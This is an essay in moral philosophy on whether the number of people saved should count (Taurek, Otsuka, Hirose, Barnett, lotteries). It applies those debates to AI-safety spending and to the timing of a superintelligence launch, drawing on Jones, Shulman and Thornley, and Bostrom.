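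According to Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Scanlon later wrote that the part of his book about this question had seemed to him the least satisfactory. Brooks agrees with Otsuka that the claims combine, but he doesn't think this makes Scanlon a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results. For example, a rescuer who might drown can still weigh her own claim against those of the people in the water. So the tie-breaking argument may well reach the right answer, but it needs to add claims to do so.

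### Hirose's argument

Iwao Hirose took a different route in 2001, restating an argument that Kamm had published in 1993. It compares the two outcomes that the rescuer can bring about with a third, in which Bob survives alone:

1. Saving Alan alone is exactly as good as saving Bob alone, because it makes no difference who they are. (Impartiality)
2. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Christine and worse for nobody. (Pareto)
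3. If one outcome is better than another, it is also better than anything exactly as good as that other outcome. (Transitivity)
4. So saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan.

The reasoning in step 3 also holds for height. If two brothers are equally tall and their sister is taller than one of them, she is taller than both. Otsuka's skeptic already accepts the reasoning behind step 2, and no step adds one person's loss to another's. We can compare one person with a million by pairing that person with any single member of the million in step 1 and bringing in the other 999,999 at step 2.

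The argument ranks whole outcomes as better or worse, which some people would call aggregation. According to a review of Hirose's later book, *Moral Aggregation*, he distinguishes adding up well-being from a more abstract kind of aggregation, which he calls formal aggregation and sets out to defend. A critic who objects only to totals therefore has no objection to this argument, but anyone who denies, as Taurek does, that an outcome can be worse without being worse for a particular person will object to the ranking itself.

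Brooks's simpler objection is that the rescuer cannot save Bob alone. The boats in his example hold either Alan or both of the others, so step 1 compares rescuing Alan with an option the rescuer doesn't have. This doesn't seem to defeat the argument, since a traveler can work out that the train is better than the bus by comparing both with a taxi that isn't running today.

However, what a person is allowed to do can depend on what else is possible. In Otsuka's example, a drug can save any one of three people. The rescuer is about to give it to A when she finds an herb that makes it strong enough for two. The skeptic will say that she must now save two people, but can choose any two. Then it becomes impossible to save A together with either of the others, so she can save B and C, or just one person. Normally, when someone must do one of several things and all but one become impossible, she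 has to do the one that remains. For example, a cardholder who can't pay off the balance has to pay the interest. By this rule, the rescuer would have to save B and C. But the skeptic can consistently say that she may go back to saving A alone, because the only objection to that was that she could have saved someone else with him.

Hirose's conclusion is about which outcome is better, so it doesn't refute a skeptic who talks only about what a rescuer may do. To show that the rescuer has a duty to save the larger group, Hirose would need to add that a rescuer who loses nothing either way must choose the better outcome. That seems right to most people, though Doggett tries to deny it with examples of passing over the happier or healthier patient.

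If the argument works, it gives a rescuer a reason to save more people when all of them face the same harm at the same odds, but it would not establish much more. Step 1 fails if Alan is certain to die and Bob has a one-in-a-million risk, so the argument can't show that many small chances of death add up to more than a certain death. Step 2 requires that rescue be better for Christine, so the argument doesn't justify adding people who may never exist to the total. Arthur, the philanthropist who could pay for ten operations or for AI security research, would learn only that ten certain deaths are worse than one.

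### Neither better, worse nor equal

A skeptic's best reply to Hirose's argument is to reject step 1. Suppose that someone has to choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a teacher, and finds neither job better. An extra $100 a year for teaching probably wouldn't make it the better choice, though it would if the jobs were exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang says that such options are on a par, meaning that a person can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Others call them incomparable or only roughly equal.

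Muñoz suggests that Taurek should say the same about Alan's death and Bob's. Each is a loss to a different person, and saving one man does not give the other his life back. If their rescues are on a par, adding Christine to Bob's rescue makes it better than it was, but need not make it better than Alan's. Parfit and Kamm have both said similar things about comparing losses to different people, so this reply is not ad hoc.

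But Christine's life is a much bigger improvement than $100 a year. The would-be nurse might change her mind for $100,000 even if she wouldn't for $100. Kamm makes the related point that saving one person's arm may be on a par with saving another's, though both are worse than saving a third person's life. When options are on a par, a large difference often decides between them even though a small one doesn't. So parity fits Taurek's view less well than it fits the moderate view that numbers count only when the groups differ greatly in size. To hold that even a million extra lives never decide the matter, Taurek has to rely mainly on the separateness of persons and say that no gain to other people could make up for what Alan loses.

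Some philosophers reject parity because people who can't rank all their options may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off than they started. Muñoz replies that this objection would also apply to many of Taurek's opponents, whose views leave some options unranked too.

### Three pills and four patients

Otsuka also argues against skeptics who ignore numbers but still compare the severity of harms. In the example, four patients have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer has three pills. For three of the patients, one pill restores two limbs and further pills do nothing more. The fourth patient regains one limb with each pill.

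| Option | Group of three | Fourth patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three regain two limbs each | Regains none |
| 2 | Two regain two limbs each | Regains one |
| 3 | One regains two limbs | Regains two |
| 4 | Nobody regains any | Regains three |

The skeptic prefers option 1 to option 2, because the last pill can restore two limbs to one person or only one limb to another. For the same reason, she prefers 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. But she refuses to add up the benefits to the group, so when she compares 4 with 1, she weighs three limbs for one person against two for another and prefers 4. Whichever option she picks, she therefore prefers a different one. Someone who adds up the benefits to the three patients can avoid this cycle by ranking option 1 above option 4.

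*Don't Count on Taurek* describes a reply by Kirsten Meyer. She thinks that when people start out equally badly off and each would gain something serious, nobody has the stronger claim, so the rescuer should distribute the pills by chance. The paper's counterexample is two people falling into volcanoes, one of whom would suffer far more than the other. Both harms are serious, but it seems clear that a rescuer who can reach only one person should save the one who would suffer more.

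Taurek can avoid Otsuka's circle, but only because he doesn't require an outsider to prevent the greater harm. Otsuka admits that people who count numbers can also go in a circle, through a long series of choices between fewer people in worse pain and more people in slightly milder pain. But Otsuka's pills case produces a circle with only four options and large differences between them, which makes the careful, common-sense version of numbers skepticism look much less stable.

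### Saving the five to be on the safe side

Muñoz lists a few arguments against Taurek that may yet succeed. One of them, by Sung (2022), starts from uncertainty about morality and doesn't try to prove that numbers count. Suppose the owner of the drug is 99% sure that Taurek is right. If Taurek is right, she does nothing wrong by saving the five, but if he is wrong, saving David instead would be a terrible mistake. So she should save the five, even though she thinks she probably doesn't have to.

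This argument works only against the simple version of Taurek's view, on which the rescuer may save either group. If she also thinks she may have a duty to give everyone an equal chance, saving the five outright could also be wrong. Sung accepts this but still concludes that she should never save David outright, since believers in equal chances would condemn that too.

One worry is that the same reasoning would require people to die for strangers. Some utilitarians think you must enter a burning building to save two people even if it kills you, and hardly anyone thinks it would be wrong to go in. One of Sung's replies is that you have your own reasons to stay alive, while the owner of the drug has no such reason to prefer David.

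A harder case for Sung is a choice between two strangers, one of whom would probably live a month longer than the other. On some moral theories the rescuer should save the person likely to live longer, and it is hard to think of a plausible theory on which she must save the other. If she gives those theories even a little credence, then by Sung's argument she must always save the person likely to live longer, which seems too strict. The argument is good advice for a skeptic who doubts her own view, but it doesn't explain why five deaths would be worse than one, and a skeptic with no doubts can ignore it.

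### Drawing one name

Jens Timmermann's *The individualist lottery: how people count, but not their numbers* (2004) proposes a compromise between always saving the larger group and tossing a coin. The rescuer puts everyone's name in a hat, draws one, and saves that person along with anyone else she can save at the same time. In the drug case, David has a one in six chance of survival and each of the five has a five in six chance. Other philosophers support weighted lotteries that set each group's odds in proportion to its size, which gives the same chances here.

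The lottery answers Christine's complaint. With only Alan and Bob entered, each has a 50% chance. When she joins, Alan's chance falls to a third, so her presence makes a difference. Scanlon concedes this but thinks the lottery is unnecessary. He says that once the rescuer has given full weight to saving each person, she has no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck".

The expected deaths for drawing a name are 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5, or about 1.67. The table compares the three procedures, first for one person against five and then for one against a million.

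| Procedure | Expected deaths, 1 against 5 | David's chance of survival | Expected deaths, 1 against 1,000,000 | David's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Draw one name | about 1.67 | 1 in 6 | just under 2 | 1 in 1,000,001 |
| Toss a coin | 3 | 1 in 2 | about 500,000 | 1 in 2 |

A strict skeptic won't accept expected deaths as the measure, since calculating them already involves counting people. But comparing expected deaths is useful to anyone who cares about both fairness and how many people die. Each percentage point of survival that a lottery gives David raises expected deaths by 0.04 if the other group has five people, and by about 10,000 if it has a million.

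Drawing a name keeps the expected deaths below two, however large the other group is, because David's chance of being saved shrinks as the group grows. But against a million people, his chance is so small that it is hardly more than a gesture, and there is still a tiny risk that the rescuer will draw his name and have to leave a million people to die. She could reasonably draw names when it is one against five and go straight to the larger group when it is one against a million.

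## Do numbers count when nobody knows who will die?

Taurek's exception for rescue services that follow an agreed policy could cover many government decisions. Suppose the people of an island buy a rescue boat together and have to decide how the captain should use it when she can't reach everyone. None of them knows whether he will be among the few or the many. Taurek has no objection if they agree that she should save as many as possible, since this rule gives each of them the best chance of rescue. They can agree to it without believing that five deaths are worse than one. If the captain later leaves someone behind, she can tell him that he accepted the rule too.

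Taurek's position is less clear for cases where nobody actually agreed to anything. In *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, a captain defends saving the larger group by saying that everyone would have wanted this if asked beforehand. Taurek says that the islanders have agreed "theoretically, anyway", which could mean either actual or hypothetical agreement. He also stops short of saying that the captain would have a duty to save the larger group.

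### Six people and a die

In *Save the Five*, the philosopher Zach Barnett argues for that duty without relying on an agreement. In his example, six people are numbered 1 to 6. Someone rolled a die yesterday, and the person whose number came up will be stranded on a small island, while the other five will be stranded on a big one. A rescuer has one ship and must choose an island before she learns the result.

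Ex post, judging by how things turn out, she is still choosing between saving one person and saving five. But ex ante, judging by people's chances beforehand, she gives each of the six a 5/6 chance of survival by sending the ship to the big island, and she can tell every one of them that she took the option most likely to save them.

Barnett builds up to this case from one in which only Alex is in danger. The rescuer has two buttons. One saves Alex if yesterday's die roll was a 1, and the other saves him if it was anything else. She should obviously press the second, which gives him a 5/6 chance rather than 1/6. A numbers skeptic has no reason to disagree, because nobody else needs help.

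Now the rescuer gets a pair of buttons like this for each of the six people, based on that person's number. If she presses the better button for everyone, only the person whose number came up will die, whereas pressing the worse button for everyone would save only that person. So six choices that each affect just one person's chances can together save the five.

Barnett also has the rescuer set all six pairs at once, since a skeptic might say that a series of choices is different from a single one. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations.

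| People given the better button | Combinations | Survivors | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 or 2 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 or 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 or 5 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 or 6 | 4.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The argument relies only on the principle that a rescuer should improve one person's chance of survival when this affects nobody else. It doesn't use the last column, which a skeptic would reject. If a combination gives someone the worse button, the rescuer can switch that person to the better one and leave the other five as they are. This rules out every combination except the one that gives everybody the better button, and that combination saves the five.

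Barnett uses "the hard line" for the view that the rescuer has no duty to save the five even here. Someone who holds this view could say that the rescuer doesn't have to press the better button for Alex. But then she presumably wouldn't have to raise someone's chance of survival from 1% to 99% either, which comes close to saying that nobody ever has a duty to rescue anyone.

A hardliner could instead prefer one of the six combinations that might save everybody, and some contractualists would, because giving everyone the better button guarantees that somebody will die and have a complaint. But each of these combinations has only a 1/6 chance of saving all six people, and otherwise two die. The rescuer would also have to explain to one person why she cut his chance of survival from 5/6 to 1/6 without improving anyone else's.

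The skeptic's remaining option is to accept the duty when there are 64 combinations but deny it when the rescuer can only choose between the two islands. The skeptic gave a similar answer in Otsuka's case of the herb, where saving A alone was wrong only when the rescuer could save someone else with him. That answer is less convincing here because, even with two options, sending the ship to the big island gives every person a better chance.

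### Batman's lost form

Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, had already argued for saving the larger group with a story about Batman. The Joker has three hostages and will randomly divide them into a pair and a single person. Batman must choose which group to save. He chooses the pair, which gives each hostage a 2/3 chance of survival. Each would have a 1/2 chance if he tossed a coin, and a 5/9 chance under Timmermann's lottery, in which the rescuer draws a name to decide which group to save.

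The Joker puts Alice and Bob in the pair and Carol on her own. Then he loses the form, and at 1:00 he asks Batman to fill in another. If Batman believes in giving everyone the greatest equal chance, it seems he now has to toss a coin. Bradley thinks this is absurd. Batman knew at noon that the hostages might end up divided this way, and at that point all three would have wanted him to stick to his choice. Carol is unlucky, but Batman hasn't treated her badly.

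Bradley uses the same story against Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (2006), an earlier defense of the compromise between numbers and equal chances that Lawlor and Lang support. If a rescuer can save either 1,000,001 people or 1,000,000 others, Lawlor weighs the one extra life against the value of giving a million people some chance, and Bradley takes him to favor a coin toss. On that view, Batman would save the larger group at noon but toss a coin at 1:00. Bradley concludes that giving people a chance has no value in itself. This seems too quick, because Lawlor could reply that equal chances matter when people's interests conflict, and at noon the hostages all want the same thing.

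Reasoning from everyone's chances might also seem to justify too much. If nobody knew who would fall ill, everyone might have a better chance of survival under a policy that allowed the killing in Foot's organ case. Bradley discusses a similar objection from Kamm and replies that if killing the one is wrong at 1:00, it was already wrong at noon. He argues that Batman shouldn't change his mind, which doesn't imply that whatever people would choose in ignorance is right.

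Almeida (2010), in *Chance, Epistemic Probability and Saving Lives*, defends the coin toss by distinguishing epistemic probability, which depends on what someone knows, from objective chance, which depends on how things actually stand. At noon, Carol's objective chance of surviving if Batman picks the pair is 2/3. By 1:00 it is zero, because she is already on her own. Even if Batman hasn't seen who is in which group, he knows that picking the pair leaves someone with no chance. He could call that person "C", and learning that C is Carol would tell him nothing else morally relevant. Almeida therefore thinks Batman should toss a coin.

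This reasoning also leads to the hard line in Barnett's case, since the die has already landed. But the die has landed in Alex's case too. One button is certain to save him and the other is certain to let him die, but the rescuer doesn't know which is which. If only objective chances mattered, the 5/6 probability would give her no reason to press the button more likely to save him. A doctor faces the same problem when one of a patient's genes determines which medicine will work. If she can't test for the gene, she should obviously choose the medicine that works for five patients in six over the one that works for one in six.

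Almeida is right that a rescuer shouldn't stay ignorant just to keep these probabilities high. If Batman can find out where the hostages are, he may discover a way to save people he would otherwise have missed. But it doesn't follow that he should ignore the evidence he has when he can't find out more.

*In Defense of Batman* (Lang and Lawlor 2013) explains why Batman can stick to his choice even if he believes in equal chances. When he chose the pair at noon, he took whoever would be in it out of danger. Tossing a coin at 1:00 would put Alice and Bob back in danger. Likewise, if there were only two hostages and a coin had already favored Bob, Batman should write Bob's name on the new form without tossing again. But suppose the Joker tears up the form and reveals that he had divided the hostages before Batman chose. Batman's choice would then have protected nobody, so Lang and Lawlor think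 he should toss a coin.

Their explanation also avoids Bradley's conclusion that a sore throat can by itself decide who lives. Bradley thinks that if saving one hostage rather than another would also let Batman cure a third hostage's sore throat, Batman should save the first. Lang and Lawlor can say that Batman should keep to his earlier choice without accepting this.

This is a good reply to Bradley, but it doesn't help much against Barnett, whose rescuer chooses only once and has no earlier decision to honor.

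### What would the rescuer have to learn?

A skeptic can accept the duty to save the five in the die case but deny it in David's case, because by then the rescuer knows who will die. Barnett calls this the soft line. Anyone who takes this line has to say what kind of knowledge removes the duty.

Suppose the rescuer decides to call whoever is on the small island "Sam". She can now say that Sam will die if she saves the five, but she has only made up a name. Suppose instead that she labels the six people A to F in alphabetical order of surname and learns that B is on the small island. This is real information, but Barnett doubts that such a tiny fact could cancel a duty to save five people. He doesn't think full names, photographs or social security numbers would cancel it either.

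The soft liner could answer that what matters is whether the rescuer can still tell everyone that she gave them their best chance. Once she knows where B is, she can't say this to B. This distinction is principled, but it means that her duty to five strangers could disappear because she read a list showing where B is.

Barnett thinks the skeptic does better to appeal to much more detailed knowledge of the people involved. The philosopher Caspar Hare has argued that such knowledge can change what it is right or rational to do, though he doesn't apply the idea to Taurek's problem. On this version of the soft line, the rescuer may save the one only if she is closely acquainted with the people involved and knows which of them is on the small island.

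But this leaves very few cases for Taurek's view to cover. Many people who think numbers count already make an exception for close friends, so the rescuer would need to know all six people well and still not care about any of them more than the others. A mail carrier who had known six families for years might qualify, but a government or a charity sending aid abroad almost never would, and the rescuer in Taurek's own case, who faces six strangers, would not.

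On Henning's view in *Numbers without aggregation* (2023), the rescuer should defer to the majority of those in danger, so the question of what she has to know doesn't arise. If she can't ask them, she should go by her best estimate of how they would vote. He compares this to telling firefighters what to save from a friend's burning house. If you know your friend would rather save her stamp collection than her diary, you should tell them to save the stamps, even if you think she would be better off with the diary.

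If people generally vote for their own survival, Barnett's six would choose the big island unanimously before they knew where they were going. After they found out, the five would still outvote the one, so what the rescuer should do wouldn't change. The drawback of Henning's view is that numbers count only as far as the voters want them to. If most of the people in danger voted for a coin toss, the rescuer would have to toss a coin.

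### Statistical victims

A statistical victim is someone who will die if nothing is done but whose identity nobody knows in advance. The ten patients whose operations Arthur could pay for are identified victims, since the hospital knows who they are. Most victims of a future AI disaster would be statistical. If someone used AI to start an epidemic or shut down hospitals in a cyberattack, nobody could say beforehand exactly who would die.

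Suppose a country of 100 million people can afford only one of two safety programs. One would prevent 500 deaths from AI-assisted attacks, and the other 100 deaths from AI failures in hospitals. Suppose also that everyone is equally exposed to each danger. The first program then cuts each person's risk of death by five in a million, and the second cuts it by one in a million. A skeptic who takes the soft line can support the first program because it is better for every citizen, without adding up different people's claims.

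If the attacks would happen only in the north and the hospital failures only in the south, southerners would know which program they needed. Barnett would probably still tell the government to prevent the larger number of deaths, since knowing where strangers live gives it no richer knowledge of them than knowing their names would. A soft liner who wants to be able to tell each person that the choice was their best chance would see a conflict between north and south. On this stricter view, the numbers count for statistical victims only if the risk is spread fairly evenly.

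The timing of the decision matters too. Suppose Arthur's country had to choose between the operations and the AI security research before anyone was ill, and the illness could strike anyone. Paying for ten operations would raise each person's chance of survival by one in 10 million, while the research would raise it by one in two million. Everyone who cared only about surviving would choose the research. Once ten people are ill, they need the operations, and the research does almost nothing for them. If they had agreed beforehand to fund the research, Arthur could remind them of that, as Taurek's captain could. Without an earlier agreement, he would have the harder task of explaining why such a small chance of preventing a catastrophe should come before their lives.

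People also don't always choose the rule that gives them the best chance of survival. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, gives the example of Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries. It gives patients who need more than one organ the same chance as those who need only one, even though the organs could save more people if those who need only one had priority. Germany's triage law doesn't give priority to two patients who each need a ventilator for a week over one who needs it for two weeks.

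Henning sees nothing wrong with such transplant rules if the people affected helped establish them democratically. He suggests they may accept a somewhat higher overall risk to spread it more evenly. The argument from individual chances assumes that people care only about survival here. If they also care about fairness, they may reasonably agree to save fewer people.

### People alive now and people not yet born

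Moreno thinks skeptics can support a government policy of sending help to wherever the most people are in danger. Before a disaster, each citizen is more likely to end up in the larger group, so everyone benefits from the policy. But she requires the ignorance to be real, not imagined as in Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society.

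This requirement makes it hard to extend the agreement to people in the far future. If the rule is to help the larger number across all of time, people alive today already know that they are in the smaller group, so the rule doesn't improve their chances. Moreno compares a donation for malaria nets with one for research on keeping AI under human control. People who will die of malaria within a year have nothing to gain from a rule that puts later generations first. They might still accept it because they care about their descendants, but they would be making a sacrifice rather than taking their own best chance. A risk that threatens everyone alive is different, because reducing it can also help people now.

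People who haven't been born can't make the agreement either. Moreno says we would have to suppose that each of them is about equally likely to be born at any time in the future, and she doubts that this makes sense. The uncertainty would also disappear as soon as someone was born. The boat's owners, by contrast, exist when they adopt the rule, and none of them knows whether it will one day count against them.

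Someone could reply that the veil was only meant to be imaginary, a way of making people think impartially. Moreno answers that this begs the question, because skeptics think impartiality means giving an equal chance to the people actually in conflict, whatever they would have chosen behind a veil. An imaginary agreement would also have settled David's case, since he and the other five would all have chosen to save the larger group before they knew how much of the drug each would need.

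## Does extinction set people alive today against one another?

Lowering the risk of extinction can help everyone alive today, unlike sending the only rescue boat to one of two islands, which leaves the people on the other to drown. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a new safety technique would cut that to 9% without delaying anything or costing anyone money. Each of the 8 billion people alive today would be one percentage point less likely to be killed by AI, and nobody would have a reason to object.

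The technique would also save 80 million lives in expectation, but this total does not strengthen the case an official could make to any one person. If a farmer asks why he should support the technique, she can tell him that it would cut his own chance of dying this way from 10% to 9%. He would have the same reason if only 80 people lived on Earth and the technique saved 0.8 of a life in expectation.

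In Barnett's die case, all six people want the ship to go to the big island, but one of them is sure to be on the small one. With extinction, either everyone dies or everyone lives. A technique that prevents extinction is therefore a Pareto improvement, better for some people and worse for no one, whether a numbers skeptic judges it ex ante or ex post.

Usually, though, somebody has to give something up. A taxpayer may have to pay for the research, or a patient may lose a treatment because the money went elsewhere. People who are already ill may die while developers wait for AI to become safer.

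### What would one person pay?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks at the cost from one person's point of view. The single "representative agent" in his model stands in for the average American. She divides her income between consumption and AI safety for ten years, after which AI may kill everyone. In the main version, she is selfish and puts no value on future generations.

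American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. They base such figures on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to Jones's agent, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

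How much she should spend depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones starts with a 1% risk and assumes that unlimited spending could remove only half of it, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter. On these assumptions she should spend 15.8% of her income on safety every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, she should spend 8.3%.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These results depend heavily on the ranges he chose. The model estimates how much to spend if spending makes AI safer, but it provides no evidence that spending has that effect.

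Population matters in Jones's model because everyone helps fund the same safety research and everyone benefits from all of it, not because the model adds up lives. His rule of thumb multiplies the effectiveness of spending by what the agent would pay to remove the risk, and spending is worthwhile only if the result is above 1. His main assumptions give 3. If a tenth as many people had to fund the same research, the result would be 0.3 and nobody should pay anything. Someone who doubts that larger numbers of deaths should count for more can accept this, because a larger population makes safety cheaper for each person without making extinction a worse loss.

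By contrast, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a social planner who chooses for all of humanity based on aggregate welfare. They also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. If the planner can't reduce the risk of extinction to zero, she may prefer not to develop the most powerful AI at all. Someone who rejects aggregation would need a different argument for that conclusion.

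### Adding up lives and dividing again

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, do add up lives. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade. They propose precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance.

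They expect these precautions to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points. They multiply this reduction by 330 million Americans and value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. They then discount the result by 7% a year for ten years.

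Dividing their totals by the population gives the same argument for a single citizen.

| | All Americans | Each American |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 181,500 expected lives | 0.055 points less risk |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion | $3,850 |
| Value after discounting | $646 billion | about $1,960 |
| Part that goes to people alive today | $517 billion | about $1,570 |
| Cost | $400 billion | about $1,210 |

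A skeptic can use only the right-hand column. The estimate of 0.1 points is Shulman and Thornley's judgment, and they think 0.5 is more realistic. If the true figure were 0.05, the benefit to each living person would be smaller than the cost.

The two columns stop being equivalent when people pay or benefit unequally. According to the paper's projections, 6.45% of Americans alive today, or about 21 million people, will die of something else within the decade. To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley assume the risk falls only at the end of the decade. On that assumption, those 21 million would pay for a benefit they never receive.

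A standard cost-benefit test allows this as long as total benefits exceed total costs. A skeptic has to compare individual claims, which isn't difficult here. Someone who loses $1,210 has a weaker complaint than someone who loses a 1-in-1,800 chance of staying alive, at least if the first person can afford it. The program would be much harder to justify to a patient who would die because the government closed his hospital ward to pay for it.

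### Surgery for eight billion patients

Besides requiring money, safety measures could lead to deaths if they delay an advanced AI that would cure diseases. In a separate set of slides, Jones (2025) considers how large a one-time risk of extinction people would accept in return for the benefits of AI. If AI only made people richer, some would accept a 33% risk. Others, who benefit less from each extra dollar as they grow richer, would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved mortality rates, even these cautious people would accept about 25%, because they care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

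Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that is far more capable than people. Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die anyway. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for another paper.

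His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

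In practice, developers could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's next model calculates the delay that gives people the most expected years of life:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if developers launch today, and r measures how fast safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. Some examples from the formula:

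| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 10% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | none | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and the work is soon finished if it is very fast.

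In Bostrom's more detailed models, caring less about the distant future usually favors a later launch, and so does reluctance to gamble with the years a person already has. Expecting a much better quality of life favors an earlier one. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to test. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, or as he puts it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says this doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or to the military.

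### A death rate that is too high

The table also includes the opening example, in which the risk falls from 10% to 9%. Under the formula, launching at once is better than waiting a year for that reduction, but only because the model greatly overstates deaths in the near future. An annual death rate of 1 in 40 means about 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. His rate gives a reasonable average lifespan, but most people die late in life, so it exaggerates how many would die during a short delay.

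This calculation assumes that a successful launch would immediately end all ordinary deaths, and it ignores births. Launching now, with a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people, means 800 million expected deaths. If developers wait a year, 62 million people die of ordinary causes, and a 9% risk to the rest adds about 714 million expected deaths. The total is about 776 million, or 24 million fewer than launching now. With Bostrom's higher rate of ordinary deaths, waiting would instead cause about 100 million more expected deaths than launching now.

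The case for speed therefore also relies on adding up deaths, since counting the 170,000 people who die every day is the same kind of reasoning as multiplying 8 billion by the probability of extinction. Anyone who thinks numbers count has to include both in the same calculation, and a skeptic about numbers can't reject one total while relying on the other.

Bostrom's life expectancies are averages, which can hide the same adding up across people. He says in a footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose superintelligence were certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% another 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. If nobody knew who would survive, each person could still see this as a gamble that raised her own life expectancy. If everyone knew, the 96% would see only a loss for themselves,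 despite the higher average.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the surgery comparison gives a utilitarian planner a decision that patients normally make for themselves. The critic said it also ignores what patients want, including happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said he was working out one part of a more complicated moral view and wouldn't endorse that part as the whole truth. He also thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, since old people worry about their grandchildren and young people about their grandparents.

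Other commenters pointed to outcomes that the basic model leaves out. AI could make life worse than death, for example by giving a few people permanent and complete power over everyone else. Medical research might also extend lives without superintelligence, leaving less reason to hurry. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify a longer wait but says progress has been slow so far.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

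These objections make the 97% figure a poor guide to how much risk the world should take, but they don't remove the conflict between people who can wait and those who can't. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict, saying that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

### Who gains from a year's delay?

The table below shows each person's chance of being alive after a launch. It uses the same one-year delay, which cuts the risk from 10% to 9%.

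| Person | Chance of dying during the year | If developers launch now | If they wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 90% | 90.9% |
| Average person | 0.78% | 90% | 90.3% |
| Seriously ill patient | 10% | 90% | 81.9% |
| Dying patient | 90% | 90% | 9.1% |

Waiting improves the odds of survival for anyone whose chance of dying that year is below about 1.1%, which includes most people, but makes them much worse for a dying patient.

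A skeptic who compares individual claims ex ante has to tell the developers to launch now, even if there is only one dying patient in the world. The 20-year-old gains less than one percentage point from the delay, while the patient loses about 81. His claim is far stronger than hers, and it makes no difference that billions of people have claims like hers. His claim would still be stronger if the year's delay removed the risk of extinction entirely, because each healthy person would gain 10 points and he would lose 80.

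This is very hard to accept. It has the same source as Taurek's view about one person against a million, but it is worse for the million, because Taurek would toss a coin and this skeptic always has to side with the one.

The skeptic could instead judge the choice ex post, by what people lose in each possible future. In some of those futures, launching now kills everyone and waiting would have saved them. A 20-year-old who dies in one of them loses at least as much as the patient loses if he dies waiting, so the patient's claim is no longer the strongest. The two claims then tie, and depending on her version of the view, the developers may either launch or wait, or should toss a coin, even with 8 billion people on one side. If she tries to break the tie by giving less weight to unlikely futures, the patient's claim becomes the strongest again.

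She might appeal to age. Bostrom discusses the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that is not much better. An 80-year-old would then have little to gain from a launch, while a 20-year-old could lose 50 years that matter. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because people are often ill, lonely or in pain, and superintelligence might change that. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. In any case, the full cup view doesn't favor the 20-year-old over a ten-year-old with leukemia, who has had even less life and may not survive the delay.

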